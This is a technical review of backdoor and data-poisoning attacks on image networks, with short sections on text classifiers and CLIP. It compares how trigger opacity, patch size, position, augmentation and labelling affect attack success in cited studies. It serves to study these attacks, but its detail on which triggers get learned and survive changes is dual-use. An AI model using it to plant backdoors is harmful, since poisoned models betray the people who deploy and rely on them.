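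Poisoning more training examples lowers the opacity a trigger needs for the backdoor to be learned. When Lin and colleagues doubled the CIFAR-10 poisoning rate to 10%, the attack success rate with opacity 0.2 in both training and testing rose to 70.7% in one set of models and 81.7% in another. With opacity 0.1 in both, it stayed near the minimum, at 11.6%.

They also trained models on triggers of two opacities at once, keeping the total at 5,000 poisoned pictures. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded with test triggers at opacity 0.1.

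| Opacity of the 5,000 training triggers | Success at test opacity 0.1 |
|---|---|
| all 0.1 | 11.6% |
| all 0.7 | 10.6% |
| half 0.1, half 0.2 | 14.5% |
| half 0.1, half 0.7 | 92.8% |

Training with an opacity of 0.1 or 0.7 alone did not make the model respond to the faint trigger, but training with both did. Probably the strong patches let the model learn the rule and the faint ones then extended it to lower opacities. Combining two faint triggers didn't help, presumably because neither was strong enough for the model to start learning the rule.

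In their simplest forms, neither the salience account nor the ease-of-fit account explains all of these results. The patch predicts the target label as reliably at opacity 0.2 as at 0.3, so the consistency of the rule can't explain the threshold. Salience can explain it, because the stronger patch stands out more, but it can't explain why adding more examples removed most of the failure at 0.2, since that doesn't make any one patch stand out more. An ease-of-fit account that includes patch strength can explain both results. A faint patch needs larger weights to change the output, which makes the rule harder to learn, while extra examples increase how much learning the rule would reduce the loss.

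The opacity threshold varies by dataset. On MNIST, GTSRB and CelebA, the square had a matched success rate above 98% at opacity 0.2. CIFAR-10 was harder than GTSRB even though GTSRB had fewer poisoned pictures, about 1,760, so poison count can't explain the difference.

Contrast may explain part of the difference between CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In another MNIST experiment, with finer opacity steps and a white patch 3 pixels wide, matched success rose from 10.1% at opacity 0.1 to 83.5% at 0.15. On a black background, these opacities shift a pixel by about 26 and 38 on a 0–255 scale. On a CIFAR-10 pixel of average brightness, about 121, a white patch at opacities 0.2 and 0.3 shifts the pixel by about 27 and 40. If the CIFAR-10 patch was also white, the thresholds for the two datasets fall at nearly the same pixel shift. That could be a coincidence, since the networks differ and the patches may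 differ in size.

The threshold also varies between runs. In another set of square-patch models, Lin and colleagues report matched success of 11.8% at opacity 0.3, 67.7% at 0.4 and 95.1% at 0.5. They don't explain why these models needed a more opaque trigger, but they warn that results for weak triggers can fluctuate because training is unstable. The jump between 0.2 and 0.3 is therefore best read as one example of a threshold.

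Other triggers have thresholds too, but some are much less sharp. All the figures below are for matched triggers on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Property varied | Success as the trigger gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Square patch | opacity | 13.3% at 0.2, 98.7% at 0.3 |
| Noise over the whole picture | opacity | 12.6% at 0.07, 88.3% at 0.1 |
| Bending (WaNet) | amount of warping | 22.3% at 0.4, 94.1% at 0.6 |
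| Stripes | amplitude | 15.1% at 6, 31.4% at 8, 66.3% at 10, 80.1% at 12 |
| Hello Kitty over the whole picture | opacity | 12.2% at 0.03, 46.1% at 0.05, 78.8% at 0.07, 89.9% at 0.1 |
| Gotham photo filter | share of the full effect | 13.9% at 0.3, 52.0% at 0.5, 82.0% at 0.7 |

Increasing the setting by half or less took the square, the noise and the bending from near failure to reliable success. The stripes had to double in amplitude to go from 15% to 80% success, and the Hello Kitty picture had to more than triple in opacity to go from 12% to 90%. At opacity 0.05, the Hello Kitty picture had some success and the noise had none, although both covered the whole image. Opacity therefore isn't a comparable measure of strength across patterns, a limitation that Lin and colleagues recognise when they suggest developing a universal measure of intensity.

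Compression shows most clearly that the same setting can produce a weaker trigger on one dataset than on another. JPEG quality 80 gave a matched success rate of 84.5% on CIFAR-10 but 0.3% on GTSRB, where the attack started to work at quality 30. Lin and colleagues explain that GTSRB and MNIST pictures are already lower in quality, so compression changes them less.

### Why weak training triggers generalise and strong ones do not

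The CIFAR-10 model trained with triggers at opacity 1.0 had a success rate of 9.9% on test triggers at 0.2, the same as a network with no backdoor. The model trained at 0.3 had a success rate of at least 98.7% at every test opacity from 0.3 to 1.0. Training with the fainter trigger therefore produced a backdoor that works over a wider range of opacities.

A stronger training trigger can reduce attack success when the test trigger is fixed. At test opacity 0.3, success rose from 16.9% for the model trained at opacity 0.2 to a peak of 98.7% for the model trained at 0.3, then fell to 43.4% for the model trained at 0.6 and 10.3% for the model trained at 1.0.

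This fall follows a regular pattern, in which models generally reach 50% success at roughly half the opacity they were trained on. Lin and colleagues call the fall overfitting, but that word suggests that the network has memorised one exact trigger. Interpolating between neighbouring columns puts the 50% threshold on CIFAR-10 at a test opacity of about 0.14 for the model trained at 0.3, 0.31 for 0.6, 0.39 for 0.8 and 0.51 for 1.0. For every CIFAR-10 model trained at 0.3 or above, the threshold is between 43% and 52% of the training opacity. On MNIST and GTSRB, it is between about 40% and 60% wherever the grid extends far enough to show it.

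A network would behave like this if its dividing line lay roughly halfway between the ordinary pictures, at opacity 0, and the triggered pictures in its training data. A trigger more opaque than those in training would fall further into the target side, while one at less than half the training opacity would fall on the ordinary side. Training at opacity 1.0 includes no pictures between 0 and 1, so nothing pushes the line lower.

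Lin and colleagues' own explanation is compatible with this. They located the neurons most involved in the backdoor and compared their activity on triggered and ordinary pictures, in one model trained with a trigger opacity of 0.4 and another at 1.0. The difference in activity grew as the test trigger became more opaque. For the same test trigger, it was smaller in the model trained at 1.0. This describes the asymmetry inside the network but doesn't explain why training produces it.

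*A4O* (2025) reports part of the same pattern. For attacks that include blending and bending, success falls steadily as the test trigger gets weaker than the training trigger. The study didn't test stronger triggers, so it supports only the overfitted side of the grid. Shokri Kalisa's master's thesis, *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning* (2023), found both sides two years before Lin and colleagues. It studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Models trained on a weak trigger responded to stronger ones, but models generalised poorly to triggers weaker than those in training. Lin and colleagues' results show that this asymmetry doesn't depend on federated learning.

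A model trained on a weak trigger doesn't always respond to stronger ones. On CelebA, a model trained with the Lomo photo filter at 20% of its full effect had a success rate of 99.9% when tested at that same strength, but only 41.6% at full effect. EfficientNet B0, another image network, was trained on a square at opacity 0.2. Its success rate was 100.0% at test opacity 0.4 but 62.0% at 1.0. A dividing line halfway along a single scale of trigger strength can't explain these failures. A model trained on a very faint trigger may learn features that change or disappear when the trigger becomes strong.

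The generalisation is also narrow because Lin and colleagues varied preset intensities of the same trigger, as Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lilith*. A model that responds to a more opaque square may not respond to a different shape.

### Comparing patterns of equal width

Lin and colleagues also varied the width of the bomb, flower and Pokémon patches. The table gives their matched success rates on CIFAR-10.

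| Patch width (pixels) | Pixels in the square | Bomb | Flower | Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 9 | 13.4% | 54.6% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 72.2% | 86.9% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 79.3% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| 7 | 49 | 91.3% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.8% | 98.1% | 99.9% |

Patch width is a poor predictor of success across different patterns. At 3 pixels wide, success ranged from 13.4% to 96.1% depending on the pattern. The Pokémon patch did about as well at 2 pixels wide as the bomb did at 5, although the bomb patch covered six times the area.

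For a single pattern, width matters most near the threshold. Widening the bomb from 3 to 4 pixels added 59 percentage points, more than three times the gain from 5 to 10 pixels. The Pokémon patch gained only about 1 point from 5 to 10 pixels because it was already close to 100%. As with *TrojanZoo*, the apparent effect of size depends on whether the tested range includes the threshold.

At the smallest widths, the differences probably come mostly from colour, brightness and how much of the square each drawing fills, rather than from the drawings' shapes, because four pixels can't depict a bomb or a flower. Lin and colleagues didn't match the patches for contrast, and the Pokémon patch may have changed the pixel values more. The comparison is therefore evidence against width as a measure, but not against trigger strength, which includes contrast.

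The size each pattern needed to work also depended on the images it was placed on. At 2 pixels wide, the flower had a matched success rate of about 85% on both MNIST and GTSRB, but only 13.6% on CIFAR-10. At that width, the bomb failed on all three datasets and the Pokémon patch reached at least 79% on all of them. The three patterns ranked in the same order on every dataset.

In other experiments, appearance barely matters. *BadDet+* (2026) tested square triggers on object detectors, networks that locate and name the objects in a picture. Changing a blue square to green, red, yellow or several colours had little effect on attack success, even though red and yellow can blend into traffic signs. The findings may differ because these squares were already well above the threshold. Lin and colleagues' three patterns are also within about 2 points of each other when they are 10 pixels wide.

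### Why a larger test patch can fail

Widening a patch moves its edges and spreads out its details, whereas making it more opaque leaves every part in place. Lin and colleagues could use patches 8 to 24 pixels wide on CelebA because its pictures are 128 pixels wide. The next table shows results for models trained on an 8-pixel-wide patch and tested on larger versions of the same pattern. The floor is about 28–30%.

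| Pattern | Test width 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Bomb | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 72.7% | 34.1% |
| Fan-shaped flower | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50.6% | 31.6% | 42.4% |
| Original flower | 99.8% | 37.2% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 29.1% |
| White ring | 98.7% | 33.4% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.4% |

All five models had learned their triggers, since each had a success rate of nearly 100% at the training width. But making the flower 4 pixels wider cut the success rate from 99.8% to 37.2%.

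Lin and colleagues attribute this to overlap. If the small and large versions share few pixels, the large one may not contain the feature that the network learned. They tested this with two more patterns. The white ring, whose line moves outwards as it grows, failed as quickly as the original flower. The fan-shaped flower kept working at larger widths, but also failed from 16 pixels. Smaller changes in width also weakened the attack less. A model trained with a bomb 14 pixels wide still scored 97.3% when the bomb was 24 pixels wide.

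The high resolution matters because convolutional networks scan a picture through small windows. A ring 8 pixels across may fit mostly within the area that a group of early neurons covers, but only a short piece of a 24-pixel ring fits in the same area. The larger patch changes more of the picture but no longer resembles the small one within that area.

The problem is smaller with low-resolution pictures, but it remains. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with a Pokémon patch 3 pixels wide scored 97.9% when tested with the patch at 5 pixels and 48.1% at 10. Making a test trigger larger is therefore not interchangeable with making it more opaque, even when both increase the length of the pixel shift by the same amount.

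### Why faint training triggers cost more clean accuracy

Clean accuracy dropped by less than 2% at every training intensity, but the drop tended to be larger for weaker triggers. Lin and colleagues explain that the network learns strong triggers more easily, so these triggers do less harm to its performance on the original task.

With a strong patch, the network can fit a cat labelled "truck" by learning to associate the patch with "truck", leaving how it classifies other cats almost unchanged. If the patch is too faint to learn, the picture is effectively a mislabelled cat, and training has to lower the loss by changing how the network classifies cats or by memorising individual pictures. In the extreme case, Abad and colleagues used black patches on MNIST that were invisible.

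This somewhat supports the ease-of-fit account, because it suggests that a network that can learn a simple rule doesn't need a harder way of fitting the poisoned data. The effect is small, though, and Lin and colleagues didn't measure how many poisoned pictures each model memorised.

### Other networks, text and physical objects

Lin and colleagues repeated the square-patch experiment on seven other networks, at a 10% poisoning rate, to check whether the results depend on ResNet-18. Three were vision transformers, which divide a picture into pieces and learn how the pieces relate. The table shows the learning threshold and the asymmetry in each network.

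| Network | Type | Trained and tested at 0.2 | Trained and tested at 0.3 | Trained at 1.0, tested at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 81.7% | 99.7% | 11.0% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 24.6% | 98.3% | 10.7% |
| EfficientNet B0 | convolutional | 99.3% | 100.0% | 10.8% |
| MobileNet V2 | convolutional | 99.8% | 99.9% | 10.4% |
| SENet-18 | convolutional | 99.2% | 99.8% | 10.4% |
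| CvT | transformer | 35.7% | 98.5% | 10.6% |
| T2T ViT | transformer | 51.3% | 97.3% | 10.2% |
| SimpleViT | transformer | 99.8% | 99.9% | 70.2% |

Every network learned the trigger at opacity 0.3, but success at 0.2 ranged from 24.6% to 99.8%. The threshold therefore depends on the network, though convolutional networks and transformers don't differ consistently. Some of the spread could be chance, because only one run is reported for each setting and the two sets of ResNet-18 models at this poisoning rate differed by 25 percentage points on one mismatched test (trained at opacity 1.0 and tested at 0.5).

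SimpleViT is the clear exception to the asymmetry. Even when trained on an opaque patch, it gave the target label to 70.2% of pictures with a trigger at 0.2 opacity. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's much larger size, but the models differ in other ways too. CvT, for example, builds convolutions into its transformer and processes the picture's pieces differently from SimpleViT. Testing SimpleViT at several sizes would show whether size is the reason.

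The asymmetry also appeared in text classifiers. Lin and colleagues used the word "first" as a hidden trigger and varied its intensity by replacing it with words at different distances from it in the model's numerical representation of meaning. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time when training and testing both used the strongest trigger. Success fell to 26.5% when the same model was tested on the weakest trigger, close to the 25% floor for four equal classes. The model trained on the weakest trigger reached 71.2% on the strongest. Training on a weak trigger again generalised better, but less completely than it did for the square patch on pictures.

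Lin and colleagues took models trained on digital triggers and tested them on photographs of real stickers and translucent pink plastic sheets. They varied the stickers' size and distance from the camera, and the opacity of the sheets. The attacks could succeed when the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than the training trigger, but failed when it was smaller or fainter. Success was generally lower than with digital triggers. They give example photographs but no success rates, so the tests show that this asymmetry can survive changes in lighting and viewpoint, but not how often.

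## Experiments on where the trigger sits and whether it moves

A test trigger can have the same size and opacity as the training trigger but appear in a different place. Its average contrast then stays the same too, unless the background differs between the two places, as it does between the corners and centre of an MNIST image.

Papers use "trigger position" for three kinds of experiment. The first trains separate networks, each with the trigger in a different fixed place, and compares how well they learn it. The second trains with the trigger in one place and moves it at test time. The third varies the trigger's place from picture to picture during training. A network can learn a corner patch perfectly and still not respond to the same patch a few pixels away, so results from one kind of experiment don't carry over to the others.

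### Comparing fixed positions

The best fixed position in Abad and colleagues' grid depended on the dataset, but two later studies found little effect of position. *BadBone* (2026) planted backdoors in pretrained image networks, and the trigger increased the rate of wrong labels by 42.02% in the centre and 41.50% in the bottom right corner. Lyu tested a vision-language model with triggers 15 to 30 pixels wide in the four corners, the centre and a random position, and reports that the attack remained effective in all 24 combinations of size and position. These triggers may have been strong enough to work anywhere, like the 8% patches on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the grid.

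### Moving the trigger at test time

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with an opaque 3 × 3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. A quarter of the training pictures contained the square. They then placed the same square at different positions in the test pictures and plotted the attack success rates as a heat map.

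The square trigger worked 100% of the time in its training position. Moving it by 2 or 3 pixels, less than a tenth of the picture's width, cut the success rate to below 50%. The test left out pictures from the target class, so a trigger with no effect would have had a success rate near 0% instead of 10%.

A companion test kept the square in place and changed the value of its grey pixels from 128. Darker values sharply reduced success, while brighter values, up to 255, had no effect. Lin and colleagues later found the same asymmetry for opacity.

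Li and colleagues also transformed whole test pictures, using a version of the square with white pixels instead of grey. One transformation flips the picture left to right, which moves the square to the opposite corner. The other shrinks the picture by a few pixels and places it at a random position in a black frame of the original size. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Network | Trigger | Unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
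|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | opaque square | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| VGG-19 | square at opacity 0.2 | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | symmetrical pattern | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-34 | opaque square | 100.0 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-34 | square at opacity 0.2 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-34 | symmetrical pattern | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |

The symmetrical pattern works as a control because it looks the same after a flip. Flipping barely changed its success rate, so the squares failed because they had moved, not because flipping itself disables a backdoor.

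Shrinking the picture by 4 pixels also shrinks the trigger, but only slightly, from a 3-pixel square to one about 2.6 pixels wide. The change in position probably matters more. A picture shrunk by 2 pixels can sit in nine positions in its frame, and only one puts the square back in the exact corner. After shrinking by 4 pixels, only one of 25 positions does. Those shares, 11% and 4%, roughly match the success rates for the opaque square.

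Changes that left the trigger in place weakened the backdoor much less. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20, on a scale of 0 to 255, cut ResNet-34's clean accuracy to 36.4%, but the opaque square still worked 100% of the time. Noise of that size hardly disguises a black and white square, so the trigger's appearance may still matter.

### How networks encode absolute position

These results seem odd for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. If a patch moves, the filters' response should move by the same amount. ResNet-34 then averages the responses over all positions, which should discard the patch's location.

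Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, explain that the borders of the picture break this symmetry. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the picture, and most networks fill the missing area with zeros. For one row of n pixels and a filter 2k + 1 pixels wide, the number of filter weights that ever touch the pixel at position a is:

- a + k, if a is at most k (near the left edge)
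- n − a + k + 1, if a is at least n − k (near the right edge)
- 2k + 1 everywhere else

With a filter 3 pixels wide (k = 1), two weights multiply an edge pixel and three multiply any other pixel. In two dimensions, four of the filter's nine weights multiply a corner pixel.

A network can use the edge of a picture to tell two corners apart. Suppose a filter's only non-zero weight is in one of its corners. Applying the filter shifts the picture diagonally by one pixel. A bright pixel in the top left corner may then fall outside the frame and disappear, while an identical pixel in the bottom right corner remains. The two cases give different outputs even if the next layer keeps only the strongest response from anywhere in the picture. Kayhan and van Gemert found that a network with just one 5 × 5 filter could perfectly classify whether a patch was at the top left or bottom right of a picture.

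Stacking layers carries this information about position inwards from the border, because each layer combines responses from a wider area. ResNet-18 could still classify location 128 pixels from the border. No pixel in a standard 224-pixel picture is more than 112 pixels from a border, so information about position is available throughout the picture. BagNet, a network whose outputs each depend on an area only 33 pixels wide, could not classify location far from the border.

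A network that can use position won't necessarily do so. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this with small red and green squares on a black background 32 pixels wide. The task was to classify whether the red square was left or right of the green one, but in training one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. They then tested on pictures with the same arrangement and on pictures with the heights swapped.

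| Treatment of the border | Same heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros around the edge (the usual method) | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Picture wraps around to the opposite edge | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Enough zeros for every weight to touch every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual padding, the network mostly learned "top" and "bottom" instead of the order of the colours. The coloured squares were 4 pixels wide, close to the size of a typical CIFAR-10 trigger, so a network could plausibly learn a trigger in the same way, as "white square in this corner" instead of "white square".

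Fully connected layers can also make a backdoor sensitive to the trigger's position. Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG flatten their final grid of responses into a list and give each entry its own weight. If the trigger moves, the response to it passes through weights that training never linked to the target label. This can't fully explain Li and colleagues' results, because ResNet-34 averages over positions and was just as sensitive as VGG-19.

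A backdoor can depend on position alone. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, divided pictures into regions, one for each target label, and filled every trigger with fresh random pixel values. The pattern carried no information about the target label, so the network had to choose the label by region. Attack success was about 100% for every label on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The ease-of-fit account can explain how the network chose between labels, because each region consistently predicted one label. The salience account can't, since a trigger stands out about equally in neighbouring regions.

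### How cropping and flipping move a fixed trigger

Most image networks train on randomly altered copies of their pictures, a practice called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, a common method adds a 4-pixel black border to each picture, then crops a random 32-by-32-pixel square from the result. It may also flip the picture from left to right. If the trigger is already in the stored picture, it moves with the rest of the image.

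Consider a 3-pixel square in the bottom right corner. The crop can start at nine positions horizontally and nine vertically, which gives 81 possible crops:

- 25 crops (31%) contain the whole square.
- 24 crops (30%) contain part of it.
- 32 crops (40%) contain none of it.

With random flips, the whole square can appear in 50 places near the two bottom corners, so a trigger intended to be fixed moves during training. When the crop removes the square completely, the network trains on an ordinary picture with a false label. A patch at least 4 pixels from every edge stays whole in all 81 crops, so a comparison between corner and centre patches can partly measure how often each survives cropping.

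Li and colleagues avoided this in their heat-map experiment by cropping the pictures before adding the trigger, so the square stayed in exactly the same place throughout training. This isolates the effect of position, but it probably exaggerates how sensitive a network would be to position if the triggers were already in the stored pictures.

In Salem and colleagues' work, triggers that varied among a few positions during training remained more effective after image changes such as flips and crops. On CIFAR-10, their simplest attack, which placed the trigger in one of four positions, succeeded 93.4% of the time after a flip and 89.2% after a random crop. Training with the same augmentations made no significant difference. The triggers also varied in pattern, so position may not account for all of this robustness.

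### Varying the position during training

Li and colleagues then trained new networks after randomly flipping, shrinking and repositioning the poisoned pictures. The opaque square now worked 100% of the time on both networks, whether or not the test picture was flipped or shrunk by up to 4 pixels. They transformed the clean training pictures too, because otherwise the networks might have learned the black edges left by shrinking as a trigger.

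The attack succeeded far less often on test pictures shrunk by more than the 4 pixels used in training. The networks had learned to respond to the square only over the range of changes in their training data.

Varying the trigger also seems to require more poisoned pictures. On VGG-19, random transformations lowered the symmetrical pattern's success on unaltered test pictures from 95.6% to 86.0%, and larger transformations lowered it further. The squares were unaffected. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of poisoned pictures, since the symmetrical pattern appeared in a quarter of the target class (1,250 pictures), while the opaque square appeared in a quarter of the whole training set. But the symmetrical pattern was also fainter, and its poisoned pictures kept their true labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned pictures.

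Salem and colleagues needed very high poisoning rates. One of their attacks trains a second network to generate the triggers. On MNIST, it needed 30% poisoned data to reach 100% success when both networks trained together, or about 10% when the trigger generator was trained in advance. In Abad and colleagues' grid, a fixed black square passed 90% success on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned data. Most of that gap may be unrelated to position, because Salem and colleagues also varied the pattern and used every digit as a target.

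Their results suggest that the number of possible trigger locations matters. The attack worked equally well on CIFAR-10 with 8 or 16 preset locations, but attack success and clean accuracy both dropped significantly when the trigger could appear anywhere in the image.

A network trained by self-supervised learning, which uses pictures without labels, can learn a backdoor even when the trigger's position varies. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a patch 50 pixels wide at random places on about 650 pictures (0.5% of the training set), all from one of 100 ImageNet classes. After training, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's outputs using clean, labelled pictures, and tested it on pictures with the patch at random places.

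The table shows how often the classifier mistook patched pictures from other classes for the target class. The figures are averages over ten pairs of triggers and target classes, and the percentages are of the 4,950 test pictures outside the target class.

| Training method | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 (0.5%) | 461 (9%) |
| MSF | 13 (0.3%) | 830 (17%) |
| BYOL | 15 (0.3%) | 1,442 (29%) |

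All three methods teach the network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Saha and colleagues suggest that the patch makes this easy because it looks nearly the same in both copies, so the network learns to detect it. In a control experiment with MoCo v2, they put the patch in only one copy, where it stood out just as much but detecting it no longer helped the network match the two. The number of mistakes fell from 461 to 52, which supports their explanation, a version of the ease-of-fit account.

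At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or about 65 pictures, the MoCo v2 backdoor almost disappeared. Saha and colleagues didn't train networks with the patch in a fixed place, so their study can't show how many more poisoned pictures random placement requires.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, compared a fixed trigger position with a random one. They trained CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, on 3 million captioned pictures. The trigger, a checkerboard patch 16 pixels wide, appeared either always in the upper left corner or at a random place in each poisoned picture. They tested five quantities of poisoned pictures, from 75 to 1,500, with eight models for each combination of quantity and placement.

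They measured how much more similar the model's outputs for two pictures become when both carry the patch, instead of measuring attack success. They scaled this increase by the normal variation between pictures and called the result a z-score. A score near zero means the patch has no effect.

With 75 poisoned pictures, the fixed patch had a z-score of 2.5 when it was also fixed at test time, while the randomly placed patch scored nearly zero. Salience does not easily explain the difference, because the patch, its size and the number of examples were the same, and its average contrast should have been similar. Carlini and Terzis had expected this difference because they thought a moving patch would be harder for a model to learn.

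Above about 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of the dataset, random placement unexpectedly produced the stronger backdoor. Adding more pictures with the patch in a fixed position helped only slightly. The backdoor from random placement also worked equally well wherever the patch appeared at test time, while the one from fixed placement weakened when the patch moved.

The ease-of-fit account explains why the fixed patch needs fewer examples, but it doesn't predict this reversal. Perhaps a model fits the fixed patches with a narrow rule about one corner and then learns little more. With random placement, that rule wouldn't fit the data, so the model would have to learn to detect the patch itself, which would take more examples but produce a stronger response. Carlini and Terzis didn't test this explanation.

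### Vision transformers

A vision transformer processes every square patch of an image with the same weights, then adds a position embedding, a set of numbers that marks where the patch came from. A trigger that exactly fills one patch therefore produces the same signal wherever it is placed, apart from the position embedding. Attention can also pass information directly between distant patches.

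In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) compared a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet. They trained each with the trigger at the top left or in the centre, then moved it at test time. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, the convolutional network was sensitive to the move. The transformer still responded when the trigger filled neighbouring image patches, and a stronger trigger worked over a wider area.

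Trigger strength doesn't seem to explain the difference between the networks. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the stronger trigger had a strength of 3 for the convolutional network and 20 for the transformer. Divided by the picture widths of 32 and 224 pixels, these strengths are similar, at 9.4% and 8.9%. But the networks also differed in size, dataset and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the transformer's design.

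Liu and colleagues widened the responsive area further by placing the trigger in one of two positions, chosen separately for each poisoned training picture. Their full attack used more positions and also optimised the trigger. It averaged 99.13% success over all parts of the picture across four datasets, but because the trigger was optimised, this figure doesn't isolate the effect of varied placement.

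*DETOUR* (2026) found a similar spread in DETR, a transformer-based object detector. Training with the trigger in two places widened the area where it worked, but when the two places were far apart, it worked less well at points far from both. This resembles the limit Li and colleagues found in convolutional networks, where attacks succeeded less often outside the range of changes used in training.

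In another test, *DETOUR* moved a 50-pixel-wide trigger in steps of 2, 3 or 4 pixels around a region near its training corner. Average success was about 83% for all three step sizes, so the trigger didn't need to line up with a grid of image patches. That result may not apply to ordinary vision transformers, because the standard DETR first processes the whole image with a convolutional network. Ordinary vision transformers divide the image into patches directly, so a shift of a few pixels would split the trigger between neighbouring patches and change the signal from each one.

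## Experiments on the labels given to poisoned examples

An experimenter can also change the labels on the pictures that carry the trigger while keeping the trigger's appearance and position fixed. This makes the rule linking the trigger to a label easier or harder to fit without changing how much the trigger stands out. Label experiments are therefore better than most at separating the two accounts.

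### One wrong label or ten

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested two rules for labeling poisoned MNIST digits. Their triggers were a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner was always dark in the original images. The first rule labels triggered images of one chosen digit as another, and they trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs. The second rule is an all-to-all mapping that labels each triggered digit as the next digit.

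Both rules worked almost perfectly. With the single pixel, the highest error among the 90 pairs was 0.09%, for ones that the network was meant to classify as fives. MNIST's test set has 1,135 ones, so this error rate amounts to one image. The all-to-all mapping had an average error of 0.56%.

The difference is small, but it fits what each rule requires. If every triggered image is labelled "five", the network can ignore the digit. Under the all-to-all mapping, it has to recognise the digit and then shift the answer, so it fails whenever it misreads the digit. The all-to-all network's error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, not far below its error on triggered ones. Its error was highest on nines, at 0.99% both with and without the trigger. Across the ten digits, the two error rates have a correlation of about 0.74.

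These results don't show which rule is easier to learn, because both were close to perfect. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to change the step size or batch size before training converged, which could have hidden a difference. The first rule covers only one source digit, so it isn't a full all-to-one mapping. A fairer test would compare full all-to-one and all-to-all mappings at the same poisoning rate, with few enough poisoned pictures that one of them might fail. Even then, the all-to-all mapping would have fewer examples per rule, because it would divide them among ten rules instead of using them all for one.

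In one of their traffic-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues gave each sign with the trigger, a yellow square, a random wrong label from the other two of three classes. The trained network classified only 1.3% of signs with the trigger correctly, compared with 82.0% for a clean network on the same signs. No network could predict which of the two wrong labels a sign would get, so the loss on these signs couldn't fall to zero. But the network could still reduce the loss a lot by ruling out the true class, and it learned to do so. A backdoor can therefore be learned even when the trigger doesn't perfectly predict one label, as long as using the trigger removes a large part of the loss.

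### Triggers taught on a single class

In Gu and colleagues' stop-sign experiment, only one class carried the trigger in training. The networks misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square, 93.7% of those with a flower and 94.2% of those with a bomb.

These figures cover only triggered stop signs. The network was never trained to ignore a yellow square on a warning sign, so it could have learned "square on a stop sign" or just "square". Truong and colleagues' single-class test suggests that a trigger learned from one class can also work on others. With ResNet-50, their wave trigger still worked on most pictures, though less often than when the poisoned pictures came from many classes.

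To make a trigger work only on pictures of one class, an experimenter would need to include triggered pictures of other classes with their true labels. The network could then fit the data only by using both the trigger and the source class. *NNoculation* (2020), a study of a defence, describes a similar condition, in which a network responds to a combination of triggers but not to any one of them alone. The ease-of-fit account predicts that such conditional rules take more examples to learn than "trigger means this label", even when the trigger is equally visible.

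### Why true labels leave the trigger little to do

In clean-label poisoning, the trigger still predicts the label perfectly in the poisoned pictures, but so does the rest of the picture.

The training loss shows why this matters. For the usual loss function, called cross-entropy, the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. Each training step raises the score for that label in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a network already recognises trucks and cats well:

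| Poisoned picture | Label | p without the trigger | Loss | Size of the correction, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with trigger | truck | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cat with trigger | truck | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The trigger is identical in both pictures, but the mislabelled cat produces a correction 99 times as large as the truck does, because there is almost no error left for the trigger to remove on the truck.

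The difference is smaller early in training, when the network cannot yet recognise any class. With ten classes, p starts near 0.1 for both pictures, so both produce large corrections. A clean-label trigger can therefore gain some weight before the network learns to recognise trucks.

### Making the picture harder to classify

If this explanation is right, a clean-label trigger should work better on pictures that are hard to classify without it. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tested this in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), using CIFAR-10 and a black-and-white 3 × 3 pattern in the corner. They poisoned 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 pictures of the target class, and measured success only on pictures from the other classes.

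When the poisoned examples were ordinary pictures with correct labels, the backdoor was ineffective with fewer than 300 of them. Even with 1,250, or 25% of the class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. The same kind of trigger worked very well with about 75 or more falsely labeled pictures.

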